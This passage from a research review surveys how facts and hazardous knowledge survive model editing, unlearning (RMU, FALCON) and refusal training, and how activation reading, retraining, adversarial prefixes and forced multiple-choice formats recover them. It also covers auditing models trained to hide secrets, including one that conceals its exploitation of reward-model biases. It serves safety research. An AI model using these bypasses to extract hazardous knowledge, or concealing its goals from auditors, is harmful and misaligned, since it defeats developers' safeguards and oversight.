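This penalty disappears once the answer is at least a margin m below the kth token. An answer can meet that condition while its probability still rises noticeably between layers, so the probability delta attack can still find it. With ROME on CounterFact, the margin defence reduced recovery from the most probable tokens to 4%, but recovery from the largest probability changes was still 20%.

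Protecting the layers can sometimes protect against other phrasings too. Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, deleted facts from LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images. When the edit only lowered the answer's probability, an attacker could recover 30% of the answers from the most probable tokens, and 45.5% by both rephrasing the question and altering the image. The margin defence reduced these rates to 3.6% and 15.7%. The entropy defence, which was the better of the two for GPT-J with ROME, left them at 18.5% and 43%. The researchers edited LLaVA with a form of fine-tuning instead of ROME, which may account for some of the difference. Even with the margin defence, further training on unrelated data raised recovery from the most probable tokens to 12%.

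### Why an edited fact survives

ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J, but the head projection attack worked best at layers 17 to 21. The old answer therefore still gets into the states after the edited layer, presumably by another route. Holmov and colleagues offer an explanation based on experiments with three other models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained a single mask, which sets a fixed pattern of weights in the edited matrix to zero, to make edited models return to their old answers. On facts not used to train the mask, the model's top prediction again matched that of the unedited model in 60 to 78% of cases. A shared mask could not have stored all those separate answers, so the models must have retained many of them.

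The researchers also used the logit lens to measure what each part of the network added. In the largest GPT-2 model, a ROME edit made the edited layer promote the new answer about 35 times as strongly as usual. Attention in later layers then amplified the new answer so that it outweighed the old one, while the later feed-forward layers behaved much as before. If GPT-J works the same way, its middle layers would still contain the old answer, where the lens could find it.

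Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, also trace the return of old answers to attention in later layers. When they put a Wikipedia summary of the old answer before the question, a ROME-edited Llama 3 8B reverted to that answer in 55% of cases. This is weak evidence about extraction because the prompts named the old answer and the researchers had selected test cases that showed the problem.

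Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) pose a stronger challenge to editing in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*. They recovered old answers without reading activations or changing weights. They edited GPT-J, GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B with five methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a newer method meant to keep each edit from interfering with existing knowledge (*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, 2026). They then used 1,000 edits to train a single prefix of 16 vectors that goes before every question. On 1,000 other edited facts, the prefix restored the unedited model's top prediction 80% of the time. A version made of ordinary text, which anyone could paste into a chat window, did so 49% of the time, and 48% of the time on GPT-J after MEMIT edits.

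These single guesses seem to compare well with the lists of 20 from the middle layers, but the comparison is loose because Baser and colleagues replaced each fact with a false one instead of "dummy". The prefix may also have learned which answers are common in CounterFact. The vector prefixes raised the share of questions that an unedited GPT-J answered correctly from 33% to between 52% and 62%, so they do more than undo edits. To find the text version of the prefix, an attacker needs the edited model's weights and many facts whose old answers they already know. Using it then takes no special access, so a defence that covers only the middle layers would miss it.

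### Personal data

All of these experiments deleted harmless facts, and Patil and colleagues tested only single-token answers, in models that are now old. Private information such as an email address could be harder to recover because it takes several tokens and an attacker has to find them all, or easier because a model may have memorised it word for word from a particular document.

Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, tested deletion on email addresses that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B had already memorised, and on invented social security numbers they trained the models to repeat. They deleted dozens of items at once, focusing on the two rarest tokens in each. Their score is based on how low the lens ranks the harder to find of the two tokens, at the layer that exposes it most. A score of 100% means at least one of the two tokens stays out of the top 100 at every layer.

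| Defence | Llama 3 8B, emails | Llama 3 8B, invented numbers | GPT-J, emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 70% | 5% | 35% |
| Margin | 64% | 3% | 83% |
| REVS | 60% | 99% | 81% |

The defences that Patil and colleagues designed did well on some of this data and almost completely failed on the rest. REVS, which finds the feed-forward weights that most promote the secret's rare tokens and lowers those tokens' rank, was more consistent and did less damage. After REVS, Llama 3 8B could still reproduce 66% of the email addresses it was supposed to keep, compared with 20% after the entropy defence. But REVS scored 60% on real addresses, which is far from complete protection. The researchers had also tuned REVS and the other methods to balance deletion against damage, so a different balance might change the ranking.

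*Private Memorization Editing* (Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues, 2025) reports edits that reduced the success rate of some attacks on GPT-J and the smaller GPT-Neo models to zero. The edits targeted the memorised passages themselves and changed all the layers, so that the model would produce a placeholder such as "mail@domain.com". The attacks used only text prompts, including up to 200 tokens of the original document. This result is useful for a model behind a chat window, but the owner of an open-weight model can't infer from it what a lens would find.

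Publishing an edited model can create a further leak. Patil and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows which question to ask. Sun and colleagues show that the edit itself can reveal this to someone who has the weights from before and after. Multiplying ROME's formula by C gives

ΔW C = (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

in which every row is a multiple of the key k. The attacker can run a list of names through the old model and see whose key points in the same direction. With a version of this method, they identified the edited subjects more than 99% of the time on Llama 3 8B, provided that the true names were on the list. A second step estimates which question the developer edited, and the attacker can then put that question to the old model. To hide the edited subject, Sun and colleagues propose adding decoys to the edit.

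To edit a fact out of a model, a developer has to specify that fact. This is possible for an address or a phone number, but a developer can't list everything a model has learned about making biological weapons, so removing all of it requires broader unlearning methods.

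## Hazardous knowledge after unlearning

To make a model unlearn a subject such as dangerous viruses, a developer collects documents about it and trains the model further so that it can no longer use what it knows about the subject, including facts the documents don't mention. After unlearning with RMU, the best-known method, the logit lens recovers almost none of this knowledge at any layer. But the knowledge is still in the weights, and retraining on a handful of examples restores nearly all of it.

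### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

Researchers can't safely publish a test made of real weapons instructions, so for *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote questions about facts that are close to dangerous ones or that someone would have to learn first. They dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. The published benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on computer security. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. They do not claim that a model with a high score could help with one, since it may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

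The same paper introduced RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. It trains a model to minimise

average of ‖h_new − c u‖² over hazardous text + α × average of ‖h_new − h_old‖² over ordinary text

where h_old is a token's state at one chosen layer of the original model, and h_new is its state at the same layer of the model in training. The vector u points in a random direction that stays fixed throughout, c sets its length, and α sets how much ordinary text counts. The first term drives the states for hazardous text towards one meaningless vector, while the second keeps the states for ordinary text where they were. If the first term fell to zero, every token of every hazardous question would have the same state at that layer. The later layers would then have no way to tell a question whose answer is A from one whose answer is C.

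ROME and similar edits target only the final output, but RMU changes the intermediate states themselves, so it should leave much less for a lens to read. On Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, it lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, and on the computer security questions from 44% to 28.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general test of 57 subjects, fell by only one point. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on half of the questions to identify the right answer from the intermediate states. On the other half, the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. RMU also removed some introductory knowledge of virology and computer security. Li and colleagues did not apply RMU to chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

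### Answer letters at every layer

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared three altered versions of Zephyr-7B in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. The first was the public RMU version. They made the second with NPO, another unlearning method, which lowers the probability of correct answers to hazardous questions and includes an extra term to protect answers to ordinary questions. For the third, they used refusal training instead of unlearning, with DPO as the method for teaching the model to prefer a stock refusal to the correct answer.

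At each layer, the researchers used the logit lens to get scores for the tokens A, B, C and D, and took the highest-scoring token as the model's answer. They scored the final output the same way, so a model could not score poorly just by refusing to choose. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, with the best layer for each version. The last column shows accuracy after brief retraining on five examples of the hazardous subject.

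| Version of Zephyr-7B | Final output | Best layer | After brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 66.2% | – |
| RMU | 29.9% | 31.8% | 62.4% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 38.6% | 47.4% |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Reading the layers recovered a good deal of knowledge from the refusal-trained model, less from the NPO version and almost none from the RMU version. The paper's text gives 56% for the refusal-trained model, but its tables give 48%, or 51% when the question is formatted as a chat. On computer security, the best layer reached 39% for the refusal-trained model, close to the original model's 43%, and no more than 30% for either unlearned model. These results support the idea that refusal training leaves more in the middle layers than unlearning does. They are better evidence than early decoding gave for Llama 2, because here the answer comes from the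 layer itself.

Small differences in the table mean little. With 1,273 questions, chance alone moves a score by about a point, and choosing the best of 32 layers after seeing the results raises the score further. These two effects could explain RMU's gain of 1.9 points, but not the refusal-trained model's gain of 20 points.

A score of 48% may also reflect less knowledge than it suggests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option on the biology questions scores 46%. A model that had lost all the relevant biology could therefore still score far above 25% by using patterns in how people write exam questions. Nobody has checked whether the middle layers of the refusal-trained model relied on such a pattern. The original model's 64% and the RMU version's 62% after retraining are both well above 46%.

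### Why retraining is usually the better attack

Retraining scored higher than the lens on all three versions, and by 30 points on RMU. Retraining on hazardous text could simply teach the model the subject again, so Łucki and colleagues also used text that did not overlap with the hazardous material. Ten examples brought the RMU version to 61.6%, and a thousand brought all three versions back to their original level. This text can't have supplied the answers, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights.

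RMU's design explains how this can happen even when no hazardous knowledge can be read from any layer. In Zephyr-7B, it changes the weights of three early layers, 5 to 7 out of 32, and leaves the later ones unchanged. The later layers still hold what they learned, but on a hazardous question they receive a state they can't use, so they never compute the answer. As with the entropy defence on GPT-J, finding nothing at any layer is therefore little evidence of what the same weights could do with a better input.

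Changing the activations gives the most direct evidence that hazardous knowledge remains after unlearning. The researchers identified the direction that RMU adds to the model's hidden states and removed it while the model ran. Accuracy on the biology questions returned to its original level of 64.7%, with no change to the weights. This attack used the original model for comparison, and without it accuracy recovered to about 55%. Reading the same model's activations without changing them gave 31.8% accuracy.

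Someone who downloads open weights can use any of these methods, and reading activations is seldom the best one. Retraining recovers more, doesn't require finding the right layer, and produces a model that can write sentences, whereas the lens in these experiments gives one of four letters. The lens is better only for someone who can see activations but can't change the model, such as an auditor with grey-box access or the operator of one machine in a run split across several, and that person still needs the output matrix.

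Li and colleagues designed RMU for models that stay on the developer's machines, where users can't retrain the model or read its weights or activations. It was not fully secure there either, because a text prefix placed before a question can raise the model's accuracy. Łucki and colleagues used access to the weights to search for such prefixes, and the best one raised the RMU model's accuracy to 53.9%. Finding such a prefix requires open weights or something close to them, but anyone who can send the model text can then use it.

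### FALCON and the limits of a layer test

In *FALCON*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) claim to remove hazardous knowledge more permanently. Their method first selects the layer where the activations for hazardous and ordinary text share the least information, and changes only that layer. It then pushes the activations for hazardous text away from their old values, towards a vector chosen to avoid the main directions along which they used to vary. When this conflicts with preserving the model's handling of ordinary text, the method adjusts the update to reduce the conflict.

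FALCON lowered the accuracy of Yi-6B-Chat, an open model, from 65.4% to 27.7% in biology and from 42.6% to 25.3% in computer security, with a loss of 1.5 points on MMLU. On the same model, RMU lowered biology accuracy only to 50.8% when the researchers limited the damage to general ability. But FALCON was less precise than the MMLU average suggests, because accuracy on MMLU's computer security questions, which test ordinary defensive knowledge, fell from 72% to 23%.

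Hu and colleagues tested whether the knowledge was recoverable by applying the logit lens to the outputs of the model's attention and feed-forward parts. Accuracy stayed close to that of the unlearned model throughout. They also searched for text prefixes, as Łucki and colleagues had done, but the biology score was only 28.9% after 2,000 rounds. They conclude that FALCON fundamentally alters the model's internal representations.

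The layer test is not strong enough to support that conclusion, because RMU also passes it at every layer while leaving nearly all of the model's knowledge intact. Passing therefore doesn't show whether knowledge was removed or only obstructed. The prefix result is better evidence, since a similar attack worked on RMU. However, that attack was used on a different model and designed with RMU in mind, so it may need adapting before it is a fair test of another method. The paper's recovery tests omit the two attacks that undid RMU most completely, retraining on unrelated text and removing a direction from the activations. There is some reason to expect these attacks to work on FALCON, because it changes only one layer and the later layers may well hold the same knowledge as before.

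A convincing test would be to train both the unlearned model and a model that had never seen the hazardous material on that material, and compare how fast each improves. If the unlearned model improves much faster, unlearning had not removed the knowledge.

### What a letter is evidence of

Most of these results are based on multiple-choice questions with four options, and new methods still rely on this format. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) measured forgetting by accuracy on WMDP questions and reported lower scores than RMU's. Another study from the same month suggests that the multiple-choice format bypasses refusal altogether.

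Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave the WMDP questions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two open-weight models with ordinary safety training. They used both the usual multiple-choice form, with an instruction to reply with a single letter, and an open-ended form that left out the options and asked for an answer in words. Each model replied to every open-ended question eight or ten times. Llama refused in about 10% of these replies and Qwen in just over 1%. In the multiple-choice form, both models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had usually refused in the open-ended form. Llama also chose the right letter about as often on those questions as on the ones it had never refused in the open-ended form.

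The researchers then used the tuned lens to track the probabilities of the correct letter and the word that usually begins a refusal, such as "I" in "I cannot", across the layers. For multiple-choice questions, the letter's probability jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen, while the refusal word's probability stayed near zero. For open questions, the refusal word's probability rose gradually from about layer 11 in Llama and layer 16 in Qwen. The jump in Llama occurred close to layer 19, where Łucki and colleagues could first read correct letters from the original Zephyr-7B model. Llama and Zephyr-7B both have 32 layers.

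The instruction to give only a letter accounted for most of the difference. On questions that Llama usually refused, adding it cut the probability of the refusal word from about 50% to 5%. The researchers propose that choosing a letter competes with refusing. As evidence, they report that switching off the ten attention components that contributed most to the letters lowered the correct letter's probability from 77% to about 65% and raised the refusal word's from under 1% to about 5%. Switching off random components in the same layers changed little.

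That effect is modest and did not appear in Qwen. The lens curves should also be read with caution, because the researchers trained a separate tuned lens for each form of question, and a lens trained to match outputs that are nearly always letters is unlikely to show a refusal word at any depth. But the large difference in the models' behaviour doesn't depend on the lens.

A multiple-choice score measures whether a model can pick out hazardous facts, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model would refuse to state them. Someone reading activations also gains little by recovering the answer letters, because an ordinary safety-trained model gives the letter to anyone who asks in the right format. The refusal-trained model that Łucki and colleagues tested withheld the letter only because they had trained it to refuse multiple-choice questions in particular.

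Picking the correct letter also takes far less knowledge than writing out a procedure. One choice out of four carries at most two bits of information, and the experts who wrote the question supplied everything else, including the text of the correct answer. Someone planning to do harm has no list of options and needs many correct steps in the right order. The RMU version writes gibberish when asked about a hazardous topic. Łucki and colleagues found some prefixes that restored fluent conversation, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes that restored the most accuracy did not always restore the ability to hold a conversation.

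O'Brien and colleagues built two stricter tests from the biology questions. The first drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868 of the 1,273. The second removes the list of options and measures how probable the model finds each answer by itself, so the model cannot compare them. Both tests make it harder to score well without knowing the subject, but neither requires a model to write a procedure.

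### Leaving the material out of pretraining

If a model never learns a subject, its weights contain no knowledge of that subject to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats.

The filter has two stages. A language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, and a simple search flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. More than 90% of documents passed this stage. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8 to 9% of the total.

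The models were trained on 550 billion tokens, and the filtered ones showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the biology questions when the answer options were removed. On multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a defence applied after training that scrambles the activations produced by harmful text.

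When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on the biological documents for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, the filtered models resisted far better than the others. Earlier defences had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models, as one would expect if the knowledge is absent and not just obstructed. FALCON still needs to be tested with this kind of retraining.

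The researchers also altered the models' activations, optimising the changes to produce correct answers. This worked surprisingly well on the filtered models in the multiple-choice test, but failed when the options were removed. The researchers suspect that the altered models got better at exploiting patterns in the options, which is another reason to doubt that a correct multiple-choice answer shows knowledge.

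The protection is limited in absolute terms. The retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which many people could afford, and O'Brien and colleagues think good training documents would be harder to obtain than computing time. Their models were small and weak even by 2025 standards, and had not been trained as chat assistants. The researchers also suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, which a model can show without any specific knowledge.

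### Later work on filtering

Filtering whole documents is crude because a useful article may contain a few unwanted sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual tokens instead. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies filtering to models that process protein sequences rather than text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made models of up to 3 billion parameters worse at predicting viral proteins but no worse at predicting others. The effect was stronger in larger models.

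Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested whether a developer could do more than filter the training data. They trained models of up to about a billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how much medical text they had to train each model on before it predicted medical papers as well as a model trained on everything.

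| Method | Smallest model (113 million parameters) | Largest model (1.03 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million tokens | 0.15 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| DETER | 0.39 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens |

DETER's advantage over filtering grew from threefold to twentyfold as model size increased, with little loss of general ability. RMU added hardly anything. In a longer attack on the two largest models, DETER and token filtering performed about equally on medical questions by the end, so DETER's extra protection delays relearning but doesn't prevent it.

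The first row is more troubling for filtering than the comparison with DETER is. About 100,000 tokens were enough to undo filtering here, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 305 million. The size of the training runs doesn't explain the difference, because 100,000 tokens is still about a hundred times less as a share of the original training text. However, the two studies measured different things. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and common vocabulary, while the WMDP questions require particular facts. Medicine is also a much broader subject, and plenty of it must remain in the text that passed the filter. Until someone applies both measures to the same models, neither figure is a reliable estimate of how much training it would take to undo filtering in a large current model.

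Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the summaries of biology papers and put the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models then did well, much like the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented this because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject, whatever the source of the text, but no combination of defences held up against retraining combined with a summary in the prompt. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) rates filtering among the most durable protections for open weights but advises developers not to rely on it alone. How much this weakness matters depends on what the model adds to the document, since a person who already has the right one could read it themselves.

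## Reading a secret from models trained to conceal it

When a lens finds traces of an answer in a model that has refused a request or unlearned a subject, it is often unclear how much of the answer is stored in the model and how much is guesswork. Researchers can avoid this problem by teaching a model a fact and training it never to state it, so they know the right answer in advance. In these experiments, activations have revealed secrets that the model's replies left out, but text-only methods have often revealed more.

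### The Taboo models

Taboo is a party game in which a player describes a word without saying it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 versions of Google's open model Gemma 2 9B to play it (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). Each version had its own secret word, such as "smile", from a list of 1,000 common nouns. The training conversations contained hints and wrong guesses but never the word itself, so the model had to work it out from the hints. The trained models never revealed their words when asked directly, and revealed them in only about 2% of replies to trick questions.

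The researchers asked each model for hints and applied the logit lens at layer 32 of 42. They averaged each token's probability over the reply and discarded tokens the model had written. They also tried a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a fixed set of thousands. Each feature gets its name from the tokens or texts most strongly associated with it.

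From a single reply, the lens ranked the secret first 16.5% of the time and in the top five 35% of the time. The sparse autoencoder scored 12% and 35%. But Gemma 3 12B, another open model, was right 54.5% of the time when it read the hints and guessed. Over ten replies, Gemma named the secret at least once for 95% of the models. The lens did so for 75%, even though it had five guesses per reply and Gemma had one. Cywiński and colleagues play down this result because guessing from hints is unlikely to work on a model that conceals, for example, a hidden objective. That is a fair reason to study other methods, but the result also means that the Taboo word isn't well hidden from someone who can read only the model's replies.

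### Three kinds of secret

A follow-up paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), used new Taboo models for the words "gold", "moon" and "flag", and added two other kinds of secret. One model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an ordinary question and an instruction written in Base64, a standard code that represents text as letters and digits. It might decode the instruction as "deliver your message as a telegram" and obey it, but it never reveals what the instruction says. The other models, again based on Gemma 2 9B, deny knowing the user's gender but answer questions about subjects such as iron intake as if the user were a woman or, in another version, a man.

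The researchers mixed ten times as much unrelated chat data as secret-related data into the training set. In an earlier draft, they had left out the unrelated data for the word and gender models, and training had biased those models' activations so strongly towards the secret that the word was unrealistically easy to read. The first 20 Taboo models were also trained without unrelated data, so their lens scores may be too high.

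The auditor, a small language model, guessed the secret from one reply, with or without extra evidence. Some replies were to ordinary questions, such as a request for a hint, and others were to direct demands for the secret. The table gives the auditor's score for both, with ordinary questions first.

| Auditor's evidence | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 42% / 1% | 24% / 13% | 52% / 50% |
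| Logit lens | 84% / 4% | 19% / 21% | 68% / 66% |
| Tokens closest to the activation | 85% / 3% | 49% / 52% | 56% / 58% |
| Sparse autoencoder descriptions | 62% / 1% | 20% / 26% | 85% / 87% |
| Reply started by the attacker | – / 4% | – / 96% | – / 95% |
| User's message completed by the model | – / 7% | – / 97% | – / 98% |

For the word and the gender, the score is the share of correct guesses, so random guessing scores 50% on the gender. For the instruction, the auditor had five guesses, and the score is the highest similarity rating GPT-4 gave to any of them.

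With ordinary questions, reading activations helped a great deal. The lens doubled the auditor's success on the secret word, although the auditor received a list of 100 tokens and could use the hint to choose among them. As a control, the researchers gave the auditor the same kind of evidence from the original Gemma, which has no secret. Its success on the word then fell to 19%, worse than with no extra evidence, so the useful information must have come from the secret-keeping model. Sparse autoencoder descriptions worked best for gender, possibly because gender is a broad concept and not a particular next word. In the same control, the auditor scored exactly 50% on gender with these descriptions.

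When prompts demanded the word directly, the lens raised the auditor's success only from 1% to 4%. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can refuse such a demand without using the secret. An attacker who wants to read the word from activations therefore does better to ask for a hint, which the model can't write without using the word.

The text-only methods in the last two rows were far more effective for the instruction and the gender. In one, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model completes it. In the other, the model writes the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep the secret may not apply. Both methods need more control than a normal chat window gives. In preliminary tests, ten different openings for the reply revealed the gender between 45% and 88% of the time, and the researchers chose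 the best one by checking against the known answer. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't choose an opening, or a layer for the lens, in this way.

### Turning activations into sentences

A lens produces a list of tokens that someone still has to interpret. Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model to do the interpreting. It takes an activation from one run and inserts it into another in place of a placeholder token, with a prompt that leads the model to describe the inserted activation. This needs no training, but an ordinary model has not been trained to treat a middle-layer activation as part of its input, and the results can depend heavily on the prompt.

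Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models for the task. An oracle is a copy of the target model with further training on about a million examples. In some of them it answers questions about a text or a system prompt (the developer's instructions) using only the activations, and in others it predicts the words just before or after them. If h is the oracle's own state at the placeholder and v is the activation to be described, the method changes the state to

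h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

so that v always arrives at the same strength as the state it joins. The user can then ask the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?"

When asked directly for the secret, the oracles recovered the secret word 21% of the time and the user's gender 97% of the time, and scored 59% on the encoded instruction. The best earlier methods for reading activations had reached 4%, 87% and 52%. Text-only methods still did much better than the oracles on the instruction and about equally well on gender. The oracles' clearest advantage was on the secret word, but the comparison is uneven because their score covers 20 models and the earlier scores cover three. That advantage also applies only when the model refuses, since an attacker who can ask for a hint can recover the word 42% of the time from the text alone.

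### Whether the description comes from the activation

A model that describes activations may fill gaps with plausible inventions. It may also reconstruct the prompt from the activation and base its answer on that, so the answer contains nothing that the prompt didn't already reveal. In 2025, Millicent Li and colleagues proposed a control called PersonaQA for this second possibility. They trained a model on facts about fictional people, then gave the describing model activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name.

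Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with 100 people. They shuffled attributes such as favourite food and country among the people, so that a name like "Ahmed Hassan" gave no clue to the other attributes. They trained their oracles on the original model, not the version trained on these people's attributes, so the facts were not in the oracles' weights. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained Patchscopes. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. This is good evidence that oracles read real information from the activations, although the open models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when asked directly.

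Oracles also tend to answer even when they have little evidence. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tested a simple check on the Taboo task, where an oracle's answers were right 46.6% of the time. They sampled ten answers for each activation and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of cases, and the oracle was right in 94.3% of them. The remaining answers are much more reliable, but the correct ones cover only about 18% of all cases (94.3% of 19.4%). Repeated sampling also can't detect errors that the oracle makes consistently.

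A newer method avoids questions, which can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The first turns an activation h into a written description z, and the second turns z back into an activation R(z). Training reduces the error

‖h − R(z)‖²

and so rewards descriptions that contain enough information to rebuild the activation. It doesn't directly reward the truth of each statement, and the descriptions contain many false details. In one case, a text about Korean historical records led to a description that named a specific source the text never mentioned.

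Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem in four autoencoders that Anthropic released. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while an excerpt from its description contained "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The description was right that the text was about someone's real name, but the names were wrong, which would make it useless to anyone trying to extract a secret.

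These percentages don't measure how often the descriptions misreport what is in a model's activations, because the test counts anything absent from the text as unsupported. It would count a Taboo model's secret word as unsupported even if the word correctly appeared in the description. Lek and colleagues also ran a control in which a judge answered questions using either the right description or the description of a very similar text with a different answer. After a few hundred rounds of training, the correct answer was typically about 3 to 11 times as probable when the judge had the right description as when it had the other one. The descriptions therefore carry specific information from the activation, even though some of their details are invented.

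Successful reconstruction does not prove that a description is accurate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related system by Chalnev whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest trusting broad themes over details and giving more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. When they deleted claims one by one, removing true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

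They then tested the method on a more complicated secret. A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had learned from invented documents about 52 supposed biases in the systems that score models during training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training had taught it to exploit 47 of them and conceal this. AI auditors with access to the autoencoder's descriptions could identify the cause of the model's behavior without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable help. But the part of the autoencoder that writes descriptions began as a copy of the model being audited, so it had already learned about the invented documents. Some of its descriptions may have come from its own weights rather than the activations. An auditor can check a lead by other means, so this matters less for auditing than for measuring what an activation contains.

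*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) tested 20 Taboo models based on Qwen3-8B. The autoencoder's usual input was layer 24, but for six of the secret words, including "snow" and "ship", activations from an earlier layer revealed the secret more reliably. An autoencoder that received many layers at once did better on these words. A short extra phase of training, in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, made descriptions more accurate, but using this reward throughout training made them vague. The reward covers only claims that the judge can check against the text, so it does not directly teach the autoencoder to be truthful about a secret.

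The same study had Qwen3-8B identify an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. Qwen was almost always more accurate from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text, which suggests that the activations contain information it can't readily report. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. Someone who wanted these details could therefore give the text to a stronger model instead of reading activations.

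### From one word to a long answer

A one-word secret is a reasonable stand-in for a deleted surname or city, but a poor one for a set of harmful instructions. The encoded instruction is longer, but its full text is already in the prompt, and the original Llama model can partly decode it without special training. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends activation reading to concepts of several tokens, and checks that the ranking of candidates changes when another activation replaces the original. It may therefore be possible to read names and short phrases from activations.

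A Taboo model needs its whole secret for every hint, so a single activation can contain it. A long answer is probably different, because the model may work out many of the later steps only when it gets to them. If it refuses in the first sentence, those steps may never appear in its activations, even though its weights could produce them. Reading the activations during the refusal would then recover little, and an attacker would have to make the model write the answer, as happened with early decoding on Llama 2.

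Errors also add up. If an oracle got each of ten details right 46.6% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all ten right less than once in 2,000 attempts. Real errors would not be independent, but the attacker would still have to find out which details were wrong. An auditor has an easier task, because one correct detail may be enough to start an investigation.

Planted secrets may also be easier to find than natural ones. Cywiński and colleagues trained each secret into a model in a single stage, and expect that secrets arising over long and varied training could be spread more widely through the model's activations. Bazzani and Mossing tested a more natural case, in which Qwen3-8B had to complete clerical tasks with missing information and sometimes invented a result without saying so. Some descriptions of its activations referred to "mock license records" or "fake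 wallet audit results", and about 1% of descriptions wrongly flagged a result as invented. Such descriptions are useful for catching a deception, but they only need to indicate that something is false.

To test whether long answers can be extracted, researchers could train a model to conceal a harmless procedure with many arbitrary steps, such as an invented recipe. They could grade each step separately, and measure how much the describer makes up by giving it activations from a model trained on a different recipe. For a fair comparison, they would also allow the same number of attempts to someone who writes the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

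## Safety at each depth in LLaVA-1.5 and looped language models

Some model designs, unlike those of ordinary chat models, let the model stop early or skip layers in normal use, usually to save computation, and still produce a fluent reply. Studies of three such designs found that a model can refuse a request at one depth and comply with it at another.

### Stopping LLaVA-1.5's image encoder early

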